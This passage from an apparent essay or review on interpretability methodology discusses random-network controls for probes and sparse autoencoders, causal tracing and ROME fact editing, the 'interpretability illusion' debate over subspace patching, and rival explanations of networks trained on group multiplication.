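In the second experiment, the probes labelled each token in 500 sentences as a noun, a verb and so on. The trained network did well compared with always guessing the most common label, especially in its middle layers. Only those layers were still significantly better when compared with 100 random copies, and by a much smaller margin. Most tokens can be labelled from the word alone, such as "the", which is always a determiner, but a probe needs information about the context to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. A test restricted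 to words like "run" would better measure what the trained layers contribute.

### Why twenty controls are barely enough

The significance test in these experiments compares the trained network's score with the scores of B random networks. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among itself and its B controls, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 controls, that chance is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single control ties with or beats the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

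The test keeps the rate of false positives below the chosen threshold with any number of controls, but more controls allow smaller p-values. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A researcher who tests all twelve layers of a network would need at least 239 controls to meet the corrected threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Randomising weights takes almost no computing, unlike training new networks, so running that many controls is practical for a small model.

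However, the p-value is a poor guide to the size of a difference. A network that beats all 100 controls gets 0.0099, whether it beats them narrowly or by 25 standard deviations. Even 25 standard deviations can be a small difference if the random networks all score about the same. For example, if their standard deviation were 0.004, the difference would be 0.10 in R².

Almost any training makes a network differ from a random one in some way, so researchers should also report how far the trained network exceeds the controls.

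### What correcting for many tests could fix

The dead salmon study had a different problem. A brain scanner records a separate signal from each of many small cubes, called voxels, and the researchers tested every voxel for a relation to the photographs. Some passed by chance, like the ten attention heads in the sarcasm example. A stricter threshold or a second scan would have shown that these were false positives.

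*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake with a random BERT. The analysis takes the main patterns of variation in each layer's activations over 300 sentences from film reviews and tests each pattern for a correlation with sentiment. Some of the patterns are significant at 0.05 without a correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, these correlations probably wouldn't survive the correction, and this is the easy case.

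Correcting for multiple tests would not change the place-coordinate result, because Pythia's embeddings score about 100 standard deviations above random guessing, and even a correction for a million tests would raise the threshold only to about 5.5. New place names should give much the same R², and more of them would only narrow the margin of error. The problem is the bias term b in the error formula, which is the difference between what the probe measures and what the claim is about. Adding a control network reveals part of that difference.

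The positive results from the dead salmon were all false, because the fish could not respond to the people in the photographs. Probes on random networks differ in this respect. A random network receives the words "Caspian Sea", and its activations preserve them in scrambled form, so a probe really can decode the sea's coordinates. The mistake is to infer that training put the coordinates there.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

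Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, but it is less obvious because researchers usually judge their features by how well a description fits them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they used the trained network and three random ones: the network before training, one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one with random weights but the trained embeddings.

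A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a description of each feature from the texts on which the feature was most active. To score each description, the researchers gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and had it use the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. They did this for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with an earlier study of single-layer networks.

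A further control by Heap and colleagues helps explain the overlap. They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A good score therefore required tokens to have a consistent identity, but did not require trained weights.

A feature that is active only on the token "cat" is easy to describe and recognise, and a random network can have plenty of those. To check whether the features in trained and random networks were alike, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this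 way. The average description score had not shown this difference. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture things in trained networks that random networks lack.

High entropy does not prove that a feature represents an abstract concept, because entropy was also high in the control with fresh noise, where the features meant nothing. Entropy is useful together with the description score, since features that are both spread over many tokens and easy to describe are harder to get from a random network.

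One reason why random networks produce tidy features is that the text already has the structure an autoencoder looks for. Any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. We can write an activation as x = Dz, where z is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and D contains a direction for each item on the list. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

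$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The list z is unchanged, and the same few items are active. They only have new directions, which an autoencoder can learn. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments random networks sometimes made their input look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

The features an autoencoder finds in a random network aren't necessarily false, since they may describe that network correctly. But if they do, getting the same description score on a trained network doesn't show that its features came from training.

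### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) used a trained network and randomised the autoencoder. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one version they fixed the features' decoder vectors at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder vectors this way. In a third they let the decoder vectors rotate during training, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting directions.

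| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Fit of the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. Training still adjusted the rest of each autoencoder, and a good deal can change within 37 degrees. The fully trained autoencoder may also have learned more than the baselines did. But if the scores barely change when half of the features' definition is random, a high score is weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

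To check this, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs all reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. But three designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43 per cent. The fourth design found 99.9 per cent when all the features were equally common, so the task is possible. On a real network, which has no list of true features to check against, the three weaker designs would have looked good.

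### Interventions on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) in which causal abstraction, a method based on interventions, also produced explanations for random networks. Causal abstraction is the approach behind interchange-intervention accuracy. A researcher matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to patterns of activation and swaps those patterns between inputs. Interventions may therefore share this weakness with probes, even though the researcher changes an activation and sees what happens.

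This can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the proposed algorithm checks which of two numbers is larger and stores the answer. A random network makes no such comparison, but its activations still contain both numbers in scrambled form. If the researcher allows any matching function, however complicated, the function can unscramble the numbers and compare them itself. It can also pick out replacement activations that happen to produce the output the algorithm requires. The predictions are correct, so the researcher credits the network with a comparison that the matching function made.

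Running the same search on random networks would reveal this. If they score as high as the trained network, the score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Researchers can also restrict the matching to linear functions, which makes it less likely that the matching itself produces the high score. But this assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which may be wrong.

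### Matching the control to the claim

Each of these controls removes something different, so a score that clearly beats one of them may still fail against another.

| Control | What a clearly better score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The activations contain no usable information about the target | Whether the input text already gave the answer away |
| Spelling or wording, without a network | This simple predictor explains the whole score | Whether the rest comes from the embeddings or the later layers |
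| Trained embeddings with random blocks | Any blocks of this design would do as well | Whether the trained blocks add information or only preserve it |
| Fully random network | The input and the network's design are enough | Which part of training mattered |
| Fresh noise for each token | The method gives good scores even without consistent words | Whether training mattered |
| Partly random autoencoder | The score does not depend on learning the frozen parts | Whether the features are ones the network uses |

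Garg gives an example in which the conclusion depends on the choice of control. Othello-GPT is a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip some of the opponent's. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty was right 74 per cent of the time. This was more accurate than a control that used only the square's position and the move number (62 per cent), but less accurate than one that also recorded who had placed each disc and ignored all the flips (80 per cent).

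When the probe instead labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, it was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the control that ignored flips. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of flips, in a form that the black-and-white labels had obscured. A researcher who tried only the black-and-white labels with the stronger control might have concluded that the network doesn't track flips.

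A control can also be inconclusive. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. But language models had written these conversations in the role of users with known attributes, so the wording was meant to reveal the attributes. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its user in a way that researchers cannot detect with these conversations. To find out, they would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the attributes.

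Even a probe that beats all of these controls shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some whose activity tracked the location of places. They considered this very strong evidence that the model uses the information. But the search picks the best matches from many neurons. Running the same search in a random network with trained embeddings would show how well the best neuron tracks location when its own weights are random. Ablating the neurons in the trained model would show whether its answers about places depend on them.

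## Locating facts in a language model and editing them

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used interventions instead of probes to study where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Many researchers still use their findings to choose which weights to edit. Other researchers have reproduced the main measurements, but there is dispute over whether these show where the model stores a fact.

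### Corrupting a name and restoring it

Besides its attention heads, each transformer block contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) that works on each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that tests these parts with three kinds of run:

1. Run the model normally on "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that it answers "Seattle", and save every activation.
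2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run the model again. It can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.

The tracing effect of that activation is the rise in probability between the second run and the third:

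$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer almost directly from those states.

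The effect in the middle layers came mostly from the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers then restored a state but held the later MLPs at that token to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed did not produce this pattern. The restored information apparently has to pass through the middle MLPs before it can contribute to the answer.

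Meng and colleagues inferred from the tracing result how the model stores facts. They proposed that the middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject and produce properties the model has memorised about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. This goes further than the tracing result, because a claim about storage concerns the weights and tracing measured only activations during a run.

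### Rewriting a fact

To test the hypothesis, they tried to change the weights. Their method, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the last matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. A list of activations k, typical of the subject's name, serves as the key, and the output Wk is the value the table returns. ROME searches for a new value v that makes the model answer, say, "Paris". It then adds a correction to the matrix so that k produces v, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible:

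$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad W'k = v$$

Here a and b are lists of numbers. The correction adds a to the output, scaled by how far an activation points along b.

In tests on GPT-2 XL, the edits made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept their old answer, that answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

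Edits also generalised best when Meng and colleagues made them at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the site they had found by tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Checking one fact at a time

The layers identified by tracing and the layers best for editing matched only on average. Suppose three facts trace most strongly to layers 3, 6 and 9, and all three are easiest to edit at layer 6. Both averages are layer 6, but tracing a particular fact does not help locate the best layer for editing it.

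Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared localization and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could complete correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts traced most strongly to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, they edited in a false answer at one of nine layers and computed a rewrite score, which is the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved. For example, raising that probability from 0.02 to 0.51 gives 0.49/0.98, or 50 per cent. They also expressed the tracing effect as a fraction, where 1 means that restoration brought back all of the original probability.

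At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Edits were very slightly less successful on facts with stronger traces at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and asked how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

| Predictor | Variation in ROME's success explained |
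|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. The 94.7 per cent explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes mostly from the poor result at layer 28. And if almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict.

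But this ceiling can't explain all of the result. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, though there was room for much more. The clearest positive relationship was in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to produce the right answer with noise added to the subject. The findings were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with scores for rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects.

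None of this overturned the tracing measurement. Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing themselves and consider it a reasonable method that has revealed something about how models recall facts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the averaged tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from another developer, and still uses them to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing.

Traces of individual facts seem less consistent. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the fact linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris traced to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. This is only one fact in three wordings, but it suggests that a claim that a model stores a fact "in layer 16" may hold only for a particular prompt.

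### Whether editing is a fair test

A possible defense of the storage hypothesis is that editing success was never a good test of it, as Hase and colleagues themselves suggest. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. Suppose layers 10 to 15 each add one point to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 20 that adds ten points to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 20 added nothing to the score for "Seattle".

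I think this defence succeeds, but if an edit can work where the fact isn't stored, then ROME's success at the middle layers is no longer much evidence that the fact was stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025) give further reason to doubt this kind of evidence in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour.

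Meng and colleagues had tested whether edits generalised to new wordings and left other subjects unaffected, as well as whether they changed the answer. These additional tests are harder to pass by brute force. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, we would expect a weak relation, within the middle layers, between a fact's trace and the best layer for editing it. But the conjecture also makes the hypothesis less useful to editors, because they then can't use a fact's trace to choose which layer to change.

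The experiment that held the MLPs fixed is still good evidence that the middle layers take part in recalling facts, because it does not depend on editing. A researcher would need more evidence to show that particular weights store a particular fact.

### A direction that is normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offered an explanation of how an edit can work in the wrong place. They were studying subspace patching, a finer version of activation patching. Instead of replacing all the activations of a component, the researcher replaces only their value along one direction, which is a weighted combination of them. If v is a direction of length 1, h the current activations and h′ those from another input, the patch is

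$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. Its input is a number x, its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

The network copies its input, x, to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but it is causally disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

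Suppose x is 1, and we patch in values from a run in which x was 5. Along the direction that combines the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two runs differ by 4/√2. Multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0), which we add to (1, 0, 1):

| What we patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction combining the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
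| The first two units in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch in the third row has exactly the same effect on the output as patching the unit the model normally uses, without changing that unit. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and adds half of that difference to the second unit, which does. Replacing both units in full has no effect on the output, because the second unit is 0 in both runs.

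A language model's MLPs leave plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so the activations can vary along at least three-quarters of their dimensions without changing the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the names task, where the model must answer "Mary" because John has already appeared twice. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed at layer 8, in the MLP or the residual stream. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

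| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the right name's lead, but most of this effect disappeared when the patch left out the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the lead. In the residual stream, which carries everything the later layers receive at that token, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual-stream direction as one the model uses and call the MLP direction an illusion.

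### The link to fact editing

A ROME edit resembles such a patch. Both measure an activation along one direction and add a vector to the MLP's output in proportion to that measurement. For the edit to work, the measured direction has to distinguish the Space Needle from other subjects, and the added vector has to favour "Paris". The edit can work even if the MLP did not originally supply "Seattle".

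Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL, where a slightly more general kind of subspace intervention closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the intervention, its rewrite scores all fell below 0.001. They also proved that, conversely, each patch of this kind has a rank-one edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token.

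This gives a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues had observed. Using a dormant pathway may be fine for editing, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact. However, the close match begins at layer 20, just above the layers where tracing and editing had peaked in that model, so it is better evidence about why edits work at other layers than about what they do at the original site.

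### The reply

Wu and Geiger, who had helped to develop DAS, responded with colleagues in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally make activations vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. They see finding such a part as evidence about the network's geometry.

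They support this with the same three-unit network, in which everyone agrees that the third unit determines the output. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cancels out in the output, and a second part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which doesn't. Patching along the second part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The one genuine direction therefore looks like an illusion when tested by removing its disconnected part.

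This result depends on the length of the direction. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden activations, and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this calculation it makes the discrepancy smaller.

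Their broader point still holds, because the rescaled test doesn't detect the suspicious direction either. Without its disconnected part, that direction gives 2.6 before rescaling and also gives 5 after. The toy network has a single output, which responds to only one direction in the hidden layer, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that one direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one the network uses.

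Wu and colleagues have two complaints about the experiments on language models. First, the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Second, they point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the lead. But the average lead in the names task is about 3.5 in log-odds, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of that leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so the model is substantially less confident even though its answer is usually the same.

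The complaint about facts is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than return one memorised answer. This weakens their patching experiment on facts, but not their comparison with ROME, which started from ROME's own edits.

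### What evidence could settle it

The two groups agree about the measurements, so another exact rerun would add nothing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, intervening on the residual stream changed the answer in about 70 per cent of cases and intervening on the MLP did so in 4 per cent, close to the original 74.8 and 4.2. The references of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also list Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the illusion paper.

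They disagree about how to describe an MLP that has no overall effect. It may take no part in the task, or it may contain two pathways that carry the position of the names and cancel each other out until the patch disturbs one of them. Both descriptions fit the patching results. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first, partly because exact cancellation in every such MLP would be a strange coincidence. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. I think this is their best argument, because it means the MLP direction fails a random-network control.

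Comparing a patch with what the network does on ordinary inputs would also help. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. By that standard, the MLP direction has an effect that the network doesn't produce. But the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole state at its site (140.7 per cent against 123.6), so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is an illusion.

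*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes interventions that harmlessly push activations outside their usual range from those that switch on hidden pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a small patch can switch on such a pathway too, so checking that the patch is no larger than a natural difference between inputs doesn't rule this out.

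A more direct experiment would search ordinary text for inputs that activate the dormant direction without a patch. If the direction became active in some sentences and ablating it there changed the answers, the pathway would be part of how the model works, and the names task would have been too narrow to show it. If a broad search found nothing, the patch would show what an experimenter can make the model do, but not how the model normally does the task. Wu and colleagues could still call that a discovery about the network, but the remaining disagreement would be about terminology.

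Researchers can avoid much of the problem if they patch the residual stream and validate a direction in other ways, as Makelov and colleagues advise. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream, and chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible instead of those with the largest patching effect.

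### Choosing where to edit now

Recent work does not settle whether localisation helps with editing in general. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing scores with the success of edits at different layers in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in many layers with weak traces. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the low correlation in Dream is unlikely to come from a flaw specific to tracing. The researchers chose where to edit by testing edits in the layers directly.

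Locating facts before editing them can also bring little practical gain. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers of Gemma3 to edit. Edits succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time in layers chosen by causal tracing and 94.8 per cent in the last three layers. The traced layers scored higher on a finer test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9) but lower on the corresponding test of whether other knowledge stayed unchanged (17.4 against 19.8).

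Researchers who work on unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge or abilities) have more reason to care about location. An edit that overrides a fact may leave the original in the weights for someone to recover. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore proposes changing the MLPs that look a fact up, on the hypothesis that this is more robust than changing the components that later extract the answer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a few well-chosen attention heads can remove a targeted capability, which gives some support to localisation, though of capabilities rather than single facts.

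*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) is more sceptical. It notes that applications such as unlearning report much better results from localised components than from random ones, which contradicts its own broader experiments. It argues that this is because these applications mostly concern factual knowledge, which depends on MLPs whose role changes little during further training. Components located before that training therefore remain relevant afterwards, but the same method may do worse on other tasks.

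Where a fact is stored is also only one influence on the outcome of editing it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithms the same and varied the model. With all three algorithms tested, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from their other knowledge lost less of what they were supposed to keep. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats evidence of where knowledge is stored as one input in choosing which weights to update.

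For choosing where to edit a single fact in an ordinary model, trying the edit at several layers is still a better guide than tracing the fact, provided the trials include rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects. These trials can't show where the model had stored the fact. Researchers could test claims about storage in models built to keep a fact in a known place, and testbeds for the precision of localisation, such as *LACUNA* (2026), are a step in this direction.

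## Three explanations of networks that learned group multiplication

Networks trained on textbook mathematics are good subjects for testing claims about algorithms. Researchers know the correct output for every input, can train a hundred copies with little compute, and can read every weight. If full access lets a field correct its interpretations quickly, it should do so here. Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams published three different explanations of the same kind of network.

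### The shuffling task

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. One of them leaves every card in place, and each can be undone by one of the 120. Mathematicians call a set with these properties a group (strictly, when three rearrangements are combined in a row, it must also make no difference how they are bracketed). They call the combining "multiplication", although the order can matter. Swapping the first two cards of ABCDE and then moving the last card to the front gives EBACD, but doing these in the opposite order gives AEBCD.

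The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and has to pick out their product, xy. There are 14,400 possible pairs. The network trains on only some of them (40 per cent in one of the three studies) and has to get the rest right too. It has 128 neurons, and its score for each possible answer z is

$$\text{score}(z) = c(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

Each neuron has one number for x and one for y, and adds them. ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The result raises or lowers the score of each possible answer by an amount that depends on the weight u. In this form, the whole network is about 46,000 numbers.

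### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns shuffles into matrices, which are grids of numbers. We can write any shuffle of five cards as a five-by-five matrix of zeros with a 1 for each card, placed to show where the card starts and ends up. Multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of their product. Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation, and can build all of a group's representations from a short list of "irreducible" ones. The five-by-five matrices contain one of these, the standard representation, whose matrices are four-by-four. Another, the sign representation, gives each shuffle a single number, which is 1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

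The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of x and y.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of xy.
3. For each candidate z, multiply by the matrix that undoes z, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

With five-by-five grids, the sum in the third step is the number of cards that z puts in the right place. The right answer scores 5, and a wrong one scores at most 3, because if one card is out of place, another must be too.

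Chughtai and colleagues examined one network in detail. The sign and standard representations together explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its scores and almost all of the variation in its input weights. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and 2 were always off. They could recover the product matrix from the activations almost exactly. When they removed the directions that carried the standard product matrix, the loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

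The team replicated these findings in networks trained on seven groups, with two designs and four seeds for each, although the choice of representations varied with the seed. They concluded that all the networks used their algorithm. But their evidence for the second step showed only that the product matrix could be read from the activations and that the network needed the part of the activations that carried it, not that the neurons had multiplied two matrices.

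### Following one card

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, training 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. They noticed that each neuron produced nearly the same number for every shuffle within a given family.

These families are called cosets. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles leave the fifth card in place, and they form a subgroup, a smaller group within the large one. The 24 shuffles that send the fifth card to the first position are a coset of this subgroup, as are the 24 that send it to the second, and so on. The group of 120 has only 156 subgroups, so the team could compare every neuron with all of them. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

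The team then worked out how such neurons could find the answer. For example, one neuron checks whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. The earlier shuffle moves that card to an intermediate position, and the later shuffle moves the card from some intermediate position to position 5. If these two positions match, the card from position 1 ends up in position 5. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the number for one shuffle from the number for the other. The result is zero if the positions match and positive or negative if they don't. ReLU erases negative results, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. When either neuron is active, the card has not reached position 5, and the network raises the scores of all the shuffles that send it elsewhere. Twenty-five checks, one for each pair of starting and final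 positions, are enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the one-number sign representation. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account equally well. The card example shows why. The 25 checks correspond to the 25 entries in the product matrix, so a network that makes them contains that matrix in readable form without having multiplied any matrices. Two shuffles also share a coset of this kind for every card they put in the same place, so counting shared cosets gives the same score as the sum in the third step of the matrix algorithm.

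To test their account further, the team altered the networks in ways whose effects it predicted. For example, reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should do no harm, because a total of zero stays zero, but reversing only one should ruin the networks' performance. All the results matched the predictions, and the team wrote that they became confident they understood the mechanism only after these tests.

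### Tests that a different network also passed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so the coset account can't apply.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
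|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had thought it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. But ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, the t/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons' outputs. The replacement therefore roughly doubles every score, which reduces the loss of any network that already gets the answers right.

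This comparison is much like a random-network control because it applies the same tests where the claimed mechanism can't exist. The predictions had been correct and the experiments causal, but the tests could not distinguish the coset account from other explanations.

### A shared list of numbers

Wu and colleagues found that all their networks fitted the observations of both earlier teams, but neither earlier account described precisely how the neurons work together. The matrix account treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account did not determine which numbers a neuron should give to the positions, or exactly how it should change the scores. It also omitted the constant c(z), which was large in practice.

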